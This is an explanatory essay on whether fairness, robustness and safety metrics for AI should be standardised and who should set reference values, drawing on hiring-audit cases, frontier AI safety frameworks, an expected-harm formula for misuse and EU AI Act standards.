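# Should fairness, robustness and safety metrics be standardised across AI systems, and who should set the reference values?

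## What it means to standardise a metric

Developers, auditors and regulators use metrics to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is fair, robust and safe. A metric is a quantity computed from a system's behaviour, such as the share of harmful answers a chatbot gives or the difference in a model's error rates between two groups of people. Standardising a metric means getting many parties to compute it the same way, and sometimes to agree on what result is good enough. Governments have begun to depend on such agreement. Since July 2023 New York City has enforced a law that requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 leaves much of the detail of its requirements to technical standards.

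Hiring shows how much people have to agree on to standardise a metric. The company pymetrics screened job applicants for large employers. Each applicant played a set of online games, and a model used the results to mark the person "recommend" or "do not recommend" for a position. Researchers from the company compared how often the models recommended people of different races and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US employment rules. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million of these applications and found the same when the data were pooled. But when each position was analysed separately, using the same ratio and the same limit, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning a gap in selection rates large enough, and unlikely enough to be chance, to prompt scrutiny under US guidance.

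Nobody can check a claim that a system is fair until somebody has specified which quantity to compute, which test method to use, which measurement reference to compare against, and which acceptance limit to apply.

### The four decisions

The usual fairness metric in American hiring is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) also lists two alternatives, the difference between the groups' selection rates and the same difference among qualified applicants only. These metrics can give different impressions of the same tool. If a tool selects 5% of one group and 4% of another, the impact ratio of 0.8 looks serious, but the difference in selection rates is only one percentage point. Comparing qualified applicants also requires a record of who was qualified, which is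 hard to get for people who weren't hired.

One metric name can cover two computations. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), auditors calculate an "impact ratio" from selection rates if the tool selects people, but from "scoring rates" if it scores them. A scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. An employer who interviews only the top tenth of scorers will not learn much from a comparison at the median.

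A test method is the full procedure that produces the metric's value: the data, the conditions, the scoring and the statistics. The two pymetrics results differ in their test method. In the pooled data, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of about 0.90. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains that pooling can hide a problem, because if a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the average. The researchers argue that the per-position count is the correct way to read the US guidance, which treats discrimination job by job and was written with a single employer in mind.

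Smaller choices also changed the result. The team excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 positions for the comparison involving Black applicants. With that many tests, some positions will fail by chance, so the team applied a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions it flags. The correction lowered the share of positions showing adverse impact from 17.6% to 10.6%. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study, so the team expects that its figures are too low.

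A measurement reference is a dataset, system or known result that people use to check or anchor a measurement. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, used one in an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, where analysts search a vendor's candidate database and draw up shortlists for employers. The audit compared the people in the database with official survey data on the city's labour force. Workers aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the labour force, but none appeared in the hiring pipeline. An impact ratio could not have revealed this, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate.

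An auditor can also check a firm's software against a known result. The New York rule includes a worked example in which a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The auditor can run the same counts through the software and see whether it returns 0.84. This test doesn't show whether 0.84 is a good result.

An acceptance limit is the value a system must meet to count as fair, robust or safe enough for a stated use. In American hiring, the familiar limit is 0.8, from the "four-fifths rule" in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Galdón-Clavell used it only as a benchmark in Barcelona because neither EU nor Spanish law contains an equivalent number.

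A regulator or a standards body can fix any one of these four and leave the other three open. New York City fixed only some of them. The table draws on the rule and on the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

| Decision | What the city fixed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Impact ratio, from selection rates or scoring rates | Any further quantity an auditor wants to add |
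| Test method | Separate results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined; real data from past use where there is enough; no guessing of applicants' race or sex | Whether to pool different kinds of job; what counts as statistically significant; how to build test data when real data run short |
| Measurement reference | Worked examples with counts and answers | Any common dataset for comparing tools or auditors |
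| Acceptance limit | None | What an employer should do about a low ratio, apart from obeying existing discrimination law |

The choices in the open column can affect whether an audit reports any ratio below 0.8. In the worked example, only Native American or Alaska Native women fall below that level, at 0.789. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Because they make up less than 2% of the sample, an auditor may leave them out of the ratios, provided the published summary gives the reason, their number and their selection rate.

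A standard can also specify a method without setting a limit. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, suggest that a standard could have laboratories fix software versions and random seeds for a baseline measurement, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results change. Two laboratories could follow that procedure exactly even if no one had specified what result is acceptable. A limit without a method is less useful. On the pymetrics data, the 0.8 limit gave opposite verdicts depending on how the analyst grouped the applications.

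### Two senses of "reference value"

People use "reference value" for both measurement references and acceptance limits. The two are worth distinguishing because different kinds of people are competent to set each.

Setting a measurement reference is a task for measurement science. The reference can be wrong, and better work can correct it. If Barcelona's labour survey missed some older workers, a better survey would give a more accurate figure than 15.6%, and people who disagree on other questions could accept it.

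An acceptance limit is a judgement about how much harm to tolerate. Under a limit of 0.8, a tool that passes half of the men who apply may pass as few as 40% of the women before anyone investigates. The people who set the limit can use data to estimate its consequences and whom it would affect, but no experiment can show that the right minimum is 45% instead.

On June 9, 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because, in its view, they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has moved to rescind its own version, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026, according to the National Law Review.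 No new finding about hiring data prompted these changes. Anyone can still compute an impact ratio, but the government is withdrawing its view of which ratios call for scrutiny.

In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell found a ratio of 0.786 for women on shortlists for mid-salary jobs, with a p-value below 0.001. The small p-value makes chance a poor explanation for the gap between women and men, but it does not settle whether the true ratio is just below or just above an acceptance limit of 0.80. Anyone who writes a limit into a standard therefore also has to decide how sure the tester must be that a system has met it.

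### Fairness, robustness and safety

A fairness metric compares outcomes or errors between groups. A robustness metric measures how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs or conditions of use change. A safety metric measures the frequency or expected severity of harmful behaviour.

Fairness, robustness and safety metrics can all apply to one product. Suppose an employer uses a chatbot to interview applicants and recommend whom to hire. The impact ratio is one fairness metric. For robustness, a tester might give the chatbot the same answers with spelling mistakes or in a different dialect and count how many recommendations change. For safety, the tester might count the conversations in which the chatbot abuses an applicant or gives dangerous advice, perhaps weighting worse cases more heavily.

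Fairness metrics are readier for standardisation than robustness or safety metrics. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) drew on 63 publications and found that work on fairness had gone furthest towards quantifiable criteria. They could offer only starting points for the other principles they examined. Those principles come from an expert group that advised the European Commission, and the group put robustness and safety under a single heading, together with resistance to attack and fallback plans. The survey is two years old, which is a long time in this field, but part of the difficulty does not depend on its date. A fairness metric needs a list of groups, which discrimination law usually supplies. A robustness metric needs a list of changes a system should withstand, and a safety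 metric needs a list of harms and a way to weigh them, but no comparable source supplies these.

### Who does the checking, and against what kind of standard

AI assurance is the work of gathering and checking evidence that a system meets stated requirements. Developers do much of it themselves, as pymetrics did when its researchers published their pooled results. Outside auditors do some of it. New York City requires an outside audit of hiring tools and disqualifies any auditor who helped develop or use the tool or has a financial interest in the vendor or employer. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. Regulators act last, and their checks are often limited. The New York department enforces the requirements to have an audit and notify applicants, but passes discrimination complaints to another agency.

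Bisconti and Galisai describe a range of assessment routes in Europe, from a developer's own internal control to a full outside assessment, after which public authorities monitor the market. On any route, the assessor can only work with what the developer provides. TalentClue, the vendor in Barcelona, did not tell the employment agency or the auditor how its platform matches and ranks candidates.

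Assessors check against standards, but the word "standard" can refer to several kinds of document. A terminology standard fixes the meaning of terms, as ISO/IEC 22989 does for AI bias, among others. A management standard describes how an organisation should run its processes. ISO/IEC 42001 does this for AI work, and a company that follows it has shown something about its procedures but nothing about its impact ratios. A test-method standard describes how to measure, and can be very exact. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) cites the US federal standard for child car seats, in which regulators specify the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C). A performance standard fixes the result a product has to reach.

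AI has many standards of the first two kinds, fewer for test methods and very few for performance. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi sort the existing standards that bear on fairness in language models into those that define concepts, those that help people evaluate or reduce bias, and those that address broader governance. They have no group for standards that set a passing score. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, drafters can either set a metric for bias in a dataset and a threshold to meet, or just list some metrics that a developer might use. One European project the institute looked at offered only "example metrics".

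Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and their European counterparts CEN and CENELEC, bring together experts, mostly from industry, to agree on technical standards by consensus. Anyone may follow these standards voluntarily. Lawmakers can give a standard legal force by referring to it in legislation, either to make it compulsory or to accept it as one sufficient way to comply.

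The EU prefers to treat following a standard as a sufficient way to comply with the law. The European Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the company as meeting the corresponding legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. Bisconti and Galisai say this shifts the burden of evidence, since the company no longer has to defend its own method in detail.

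If a harmonised standard specified that developers should pool all positions and accept any ratio above 0.8, a hiring tool like that of pymetrics would have the presumption of conformity. A court could still find that an employer had discriminated, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, but the drafting committee's decisions to pool positions and set the threshold at 0.8 would carry considerable legal weight.

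There are three main positions on how far standardisation should go. The first is that all AI systems should face common metrics with common minimum values, so that a given score means the same thing and leads to the same pass or fail result for every system. The second, held by Bisconti and Galisai, is that horizontal standards, which apply to AI in every sector, should set common methods, while each sector adds its own metrics and acceptance limits in a sector profile. The third is that assessors should judge each system on evidence from the setting where people use it, with no standard score to reach.

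## The case for common metrics with common minimum values

Under the most demanding position, a regulator or standards body would make all four decisions for everyone: the quantity, the test method, the measurement reference and the acceptance limit. Household appliances are already regulated this way. US law, for example, limits how many kilowatt-hours a year a refrigerator of a given capacity may use. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) cite these limits in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* as an example of what regulators of mature technologies have and AI regulators lack.

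A shopper can't measure a refrigerator's consumption in the showroom. If each manufacturer tested its products at a room temperature of its own choosing, the figures on the labels would not be comparable either. If each manufacturer also chose its own maximum, every refrigerator would pass. A manufacturer that paid for thicker insulation would have to charge more than its rivals, with no way of proving that the extra money bought anything. The argument for common minimums in AI runs the same way:

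1. Buyers and auditors cannot compare results from private tests.
2. A developer that chooses its own limit can always meet it.
3. Competition pushes every developer towards the weakest limit in the market.
4. A common minimum removes that pressure, and any developer can still be stricter.

The analogy is weaker for the unit of measurement. Refrigerator regulators want to reduce electricity use and can limit it directly. An AI model's test score is only a proxy for harm, which also depends on who can use the model and for what. Even for refrigerators, the maximum electricity use varies with capacity. Piorkowski and his co-authors expect acceptable values for AI to vary with context too, as speed limits vary with the road.

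In 2023, India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre published a standard that combines several fairness metrics into a single Fairness Score, and the government is funding software to calculate it. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, argue that shared tools and metrics make results comparable, whereas the EU AI Act requires developers to check for bias but gives them no detailed procedures or benchmarks. The Indian standard covers only systems that learn from labelled examples in tables, so it would not apply to a chatbot.

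### What frontier companies commit themselves to

The best evidence that private tests and self-chosen limits cause trouble comes from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, but they did not agree on what those thresholds should be.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and calls each one "unique". Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others.

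The differences are easiest to see in the companies' wording on cyber attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the texts of three companies. The threshold in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework applies when a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines its levels by what a model can do. A model is "High" if, for example, it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development. A model could meet OpenAI's High definition without meeting Google DeepMind's,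 because a dangerous ability causes little harm if few attackers can use it.

Anthropic's policy once listed cyber attacks as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided, and the company dropped the category in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Anthropic has no cyber threshold, although a separate framework that the company published in December 2025 to comply with Californian law sorts models into capability tiers for cyber offence.

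Two models from April 2026 show how much developers' policies can differ in practice. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High, added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model on this test, triggered nothing under Anthropic's main policy. Anthropic may have taken equivalent precautions for other reasons, but a customer or regulator could not have known whether it had from the two policies alone.

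The gap may matter more at higher levels of ability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent of that level at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

Shared wording alone would not make the policies comparable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, repeats the two cyber levels almost word for word. It adds that a decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Two companies could adopt that text, obtain the same test scores and reach opposite conclusions.

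Companies can also rewrite a threshold when a model gets close to it. In April 2026 Anthropic's upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In the documentation for its Opus 4.7 model, the company acknowledged that "many models already" gave significant help on a literal reading, but it considered that reading too literal and expected to revise the text. By July the threshold applied only to models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such weapons require. The new wording is more specific, and Anthropic may well be right that the old wording was a poor measure of the danger, but the company was deciding the meaning of a threshold that it had to stay below itself.

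*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. The scores involve judgement and cover what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. But a company that adopted its peers' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so higher scores are possible. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but state law sets no minimum for what the framework must promise.

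### The race to the bottom

Anterola and colleagues argue that this disorder encourages a race to the bottom. A company that adopts a weaker or vaguer trigger for safeguards can release models sooner and more widely while claiming to honour much the same commitments as everyone else. Outsiders can't show that its trigger is weaker. Its rivals then have to choose between falling behind and weakening their own triggers.

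The companies describe the same incentive. Anthropic's policy originally committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Google DeepMind likewise writes that its framework will protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection.

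These statements call for some caution, because a company that weakens a promise has an interest in blaming its competitors. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. The episode shows that the prospect of competition was enough to change one company's written commitments, but it does not show whether competition has made any released model more dangerous.

A company's choice of baseline can make the problem worse. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that if a company treats the danger from its rivals' expected models as part of the background, its own model appears to add little risk. Each company can then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A common rule could stop this by making every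 company measure from the same baseline.

A common minimum would remove the competitive pressure only if it covered every serious competitor and somebody enforced it. Anterola and colleagues think their proposed cyber limit can be checked now but not yet enforced, because no body has the power to audit every company against a shared minimum and penalise failures. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom, but it does not ask for common scores. It says that nobody can yet specify in advance which evaluations should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it would rather have developers argue to outside reviewers that their systems are safe. The risk of a race to the bottom is therefore a stronger argument for some shared minimum than for a shared number.

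### Expected harm as a common unit

Supporters of a shared number need something that works for AI as the kilowatt-hour works for refrigerators. For the deliberate misuse of AI, Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They do this once for a world without AI assistance and once for a world with it. The difference is the harm that AI adds, and they sum it over all kinds of attack. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface and lower if access is restricted to vetted customers. It is higher if the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are released, because anyone can then copy the model and strip out its safeguards.

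Suppose that criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks on dental clinics each year, that 10% succeed, and that each successful attack costs $200,000. The expected annual harm without AI is 1,000 × 0.10 × $200,000, or $20 million. A developer then opens a model to the public, and attempts rise to 1,200 and the success rate to 15%. The expected annual harm is now 1,200 × 0.15 × $200,000, or $36 million, of which the model added $16 million.

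If releasing the weights doubled the exposure, the added harm would be $32 million. If the developer served only vetted customers and the multiplier fell to 0.01, the added harm would be $160,000. Under an acceptance limit of $1 million a year, the developer could serve vetted customers but not the public. If the vetting worked less well and the true multiplier was 0.1, which tests of the model's abilities would not reveal, the added harm would be $1.6 million and the restricted release would also exceed the limit.

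This unit makes different companies' thresholds comparable by converting an ability of the kind OpenAI describes into an estimate of harm of the kind Google DeepMind describes. The remaining problem is finding numbers to put into the formula, and the difficulty of doing so varied widely among the three dangers that Anterola and colleagues studied.

### Cyber attacks

For cyber attacks they made an estimate, though a very uncertain one. They started with global cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided it among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. They then assumed how many extra attempts a model as capable as Mythos Preview would lead to and how often those would succeed.

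| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year, central estimate | Across the range for cybercrime damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
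| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with a reference value of $1 billion a year. Even the lowest estimate for public access exceeds it. To get below it, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The $1 billion comes from Californian law, which applies it to a single incident, so the comparison with a yearly total is loose.

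Anterola and colleagues warn that all their parameter values are illustrative and that nobody should use them for release decisions without independent validation. The warning is necessary because the release multipliers are their own unsourced assumptions, and they set the benefits of AI for cyber defence to zero. For break-ins at large companies, they use Mythos Preview's 60% success rate in the simulation, but multiplying their estimates for the separate stages gives 8.4%, and they don't resolve the disagreement. They also count only the extra attempts that AI brings and ignore any help it gives to attacks that would have happened anyway. In the dental clinic example, this omission would reduce the estimate of added harm from $16 million to $6 million.

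A more serious problem with a dollar limit is that the estimate hardly distinguishes between models. For a model that never completes the simulated network attack, the calculation still gives about $49.9 billion, because phishing and other common crimes make up most of the total. A limit of $1 billion would therefore bar both the weaker model and Mythos Preview from public release.

Perhaps for this reason, the minimum they propose does not depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, given a fixed computing budget and a preset number of attempts. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have reached this threshold. The budget matters because models succeed more often when they can work for longer.

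The number of attempts matters more than the proposal suggests, because whoever chooses it also partly sets the limit. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. But with the type of interval the proposal uses, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about a 92% chance in 50.

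### Biological weapons

The same method gave no defensible number for biological weapons. At the lower level of danger, the three companies' thresholds describe much the same thing, which is substantially helping people with modest training to make known weapons, but the inputs to the formula are missing. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no useful record of attempts, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. New incident data can show that an expert's estimate of cyber crime is wrong, but there is almost nothing to check an estimate of biological attacks against.

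Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Most existing tests examine the stages where an attacker mainly needs information. If a model raises the chance of success at one of these stages from 50% to 100%, it can at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds. That chance stays low as long as the physical and practical stages remain difficult. Existing tests are worst at measuring those harder stages, which laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design may be making easier.

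Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts come closest to testing a whole attack. Participants with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the rise and fall may both be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues specify how to define a limit but leave its value open until expert panels have estimated how much AI helps at the difficult stages.

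### Automated AI research

The third danger is that AI speeds up AI research so much that safeguards cannot keep pace. Nobody can list all the ways this might cause harm, so Anterola and colleagues limit the rate of progress rather than expected harm. A model exceeds their limit if it causes AI to progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

This value comes from the companies' own policies. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate over a year. These are equivalent if "several" means three. A year at double speed yields 24 months of normal progress and three months at five times the speed yields 15, so both represent a gain of 12 months. Google DeepMind mentions only substantial acceleration, which is compatible with either.

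The calculation needs only release dates and scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a gain of about 43.6 points a year, compared with a baseline of 16.4 for earlier Claude models. The ratio is 2.7, well below 5. A company could lower its ratio by delaying a release, so the paper suggests that outside audits may be necessary. The index also can't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more computers.

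This is the most usable of the three results, but it shows a weakness in building a common minimum from existing policies. Anterola and colleagues looked for a value that every company had already implicitly accepted, which led them to the least demanding wording. A ratio of 2.7 is higher than the doubling in Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic considers a full year's progress and also requires that automation plausibly explains much of it. Such a limit could stop companies from relaxing their thresholds further, but it can't show that their current level is safe. Anthropic has already changed its threshold. By July, its policy required progress at double the fastest sustained past rate as well as double the expected rate.

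### How much weight a risk estimate can bear

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues examined whether a limit on risk should decide what companies may release. A capability threshold specifies what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards, while a risk threshold limits how likely and how severe harm may be, whatever the model can do. US aviation regulators, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, the annual risk of death to a member of the public from any one plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

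A risk threshold lets a company treat different dangers consistently, because the threshold can express the risk of a cyber attack and of a biological attack in the same unit. If regulators set the threshold in advance, a company can't decide what risk is acceptable after seeing its results. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, since there have been few incidents to learn from, and a company that must stay below a threshold has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Anterola and colleagues intend their cyber estimate to help set capability thresholds.

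There is a trade-off between how easy a metric is to standardise and how much it matters. The EU already applies one threshold to all general-purpose models. If a developer uses more than 10^25 calculations to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties on the developer. Computing power is easy to count, but Koessler and colleagues consider it a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only to pick out models that need closer examination. Capabilities are more closely related to harm but harder to measure, and risk itself, which is what people care about, is the hardest to estimate.

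Older industries offer mixed support for common values. Many regulators have adopted the same limit for an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million per year, and most seem to have copied it from other industries or countries. But regulators disagree about accidents that kill 1,000 people, accepting frequencies from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

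## The case for common methods with values set by each sector

Regulators in different industries accept different levels of risk partly because the same error does different amounts of damage. A miss rate can be acceptable in a social network's content filter but unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors make diagnoses. Bisconti and Galisai therefore take the middle position, because they do not think a standard for all AI can include a meaningful miss rate.

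Under this approach, standards would have two layers. A horizontal standard, shared by all sectors, would set the vocabulary, the families of tests and how developers present evidence. For example, a robustness standard would define how to test a model on data unlike its training data and how to stress it until it fails. A sector profile would then refer to those tests and add the metrics, operating conditions and acceptance limits for one kind of use.

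The main reason supporters give for letting each sector set its own values is that AI is usually one component of a larger system. A model that predicts equipment failures does little harm by itself. The danger depends on how operators interpret its warnings, whether they have started ignoring them after false alarms, and how managers reschedule maintenance in response. People who run hospitals or railways have this knowledge of their own workplaces, which a committee writing for every sector mostly lacks.

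The arrangement should also be cheaper than a separate set of standards for each sector, since laboratories could reuse the same tools and skills.

### One set of tests, two sets of limits

Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a clinical triage profile and a rail profile could share the same tests, but they give no numbers, so the ones below are only illustrative.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to look for bleeding in head scans, so that radiologists can read the urgent scans first. A railway uses a similar model to look for cracks in weekly photographs of its track, and sends a crew to check each spot the model flags. Testers measure both models' sensitivity, which is the share of real bleeds or cracks that the model flags, and specificity, which is the share of harmless images that it does not flag.

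| | Hospital scans | Track photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 200 a day, 10 with a bleed | 1,000,000 a week, 10 with a crack |
| Limit on sensitivity | At least 95% | At least 80% |
| Limit on specificity | At least 80% | At least 99.99% |
| Test result (sensitivity, specificity) | 96%, 90% | 82%, 99.995% |
| Real cases missed | 0.4 a day | 1.8 a week |
| False alarms | 19 a day | 50 a week |

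Each model meets its own sector's limits but would fail the other's. In the hospital, a false alarm moves a healthy patient's scan up the queue, which does little harm. On the railway, it sends a crew onto the track, and a model with the hospital model's specificity would raise about 100,000 false alarms a week.

The railway can tolerate more misses because the train photographs the same spot again a week later, whereas the patient may get only one scan. If each week's misses were independent, three inspections in a row would miss only 0.6% of cracks. They probably aren't, since a model that misses a crack because of its shape is likely to miss it again the next week. A rail engineer would know to ask about this before agreeing to 80%.

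A common minimum strict enough for both uses, 95% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity, would exclude both models. Lowering it to 80% for each metric would let both models pass, but would also admit a triage tool that misses two of the hospital's ten daily bleeds.

The same sector knowledge would be needed even if both sets of limits were derived from a single limit on expected harm, as supporters of common minimums could propose. The maximum for a refrigerator is derived from its capacity in a similar way, but here somebody would have to estimate the harm from a late diagnosis and from a broken rail.

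### What a profile has to specify besides the limit

The hospital example leaves out the uncertainty in the test results. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require confidence intervals for safety-related metrics. If the test data contained 100 bleeds and the model caught 96 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 90% to 98%. The model would meet a minimum sensitivity of 95% if the requirement applied to the estimate, but not if it applied to the lower end of the interval. To meet the stricter requirement with the same sensitivity, the developer would need test scans of well over a thousand bleeds.

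The profile also has to specify how common the condition is where the tool will be used. With 10 bleeds in 200 scans, about a third of the alarms are real. In a clinic with 2 bleeds in 200 scans, only about one alarm in eleven is real, although sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Radiologists there may stop paying attention to the alarms, so Bisconti and Galisai would have the clinical profile set its minimums for a defined range of prevalence.

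Calibration is harder to divide between the layers. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence. A European draft standard for computer vision, CEN's *Artificial Intelligence* (prEN 18281, where "prEN" marks a draft), defines a metric for this called expected calibration error. Testers sort the predictions by confidence into bins of equal width and then calculate:

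expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 65% confidence and gets 75 right, then makes 100 at 95% confidence and gets 85 right. With ten bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy, so the calibration error is 0.10. With two bins, both groups fall into the upper bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the calibration error is zero.

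The draft requires testers to state the number of bins but lets them choose it. A sector profile that limited the error to 0.05 would therefore also have to fix the number of bins, or a developer could pass by using fewer. Sectors would then be setting part of the method as well as the values, and if hospitals chose ten bins and railways fifteen, their results would no longer be comparable.

Profiles can reasonably differ on how to split the data. Bisconti and Galisai propose that the clinical profile require good calibration in each of several demographic groups, because a tool that is underconfident about older patients' scans would push those patients down the queue. A rail profile might require separate results for rain, snow and low sun.

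### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but it contains no numbers. High-risk systems are those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Robustness here includes coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system's surroundings. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics were used.

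In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, wrote that it may not be possible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or to define in full detail how to measure them. It expected standards mainly to ensure that the metrics and thresholds a provider selects are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". A standard would give criteria for choosing between metrics and specify what evidence the provider must document. The JRC expected much the same for robustness.

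This requirement could rule out some bad choices of metric without setting any number. In the hospital example, 190 of the 200 daily scans show no bleed, so a model that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. A provider that reported only overall accuracy would have to show that it was an appropriate metric for finding bleeds, which the provider couldn't do.

Like Bisconti and Galisai, the JRC took the middle position and left numbers out of the horizontal standard. But Bisconti and Galisai want the sector to set the limit, whereas the JRC wanted horizontal requirements as far as possible, with additions "when necessary" for particular sectors or technologies, such as computer vision and language processing. Where there are no such additions, the provider chooses a limit and defends it, which is a much weaker form of standardisation.

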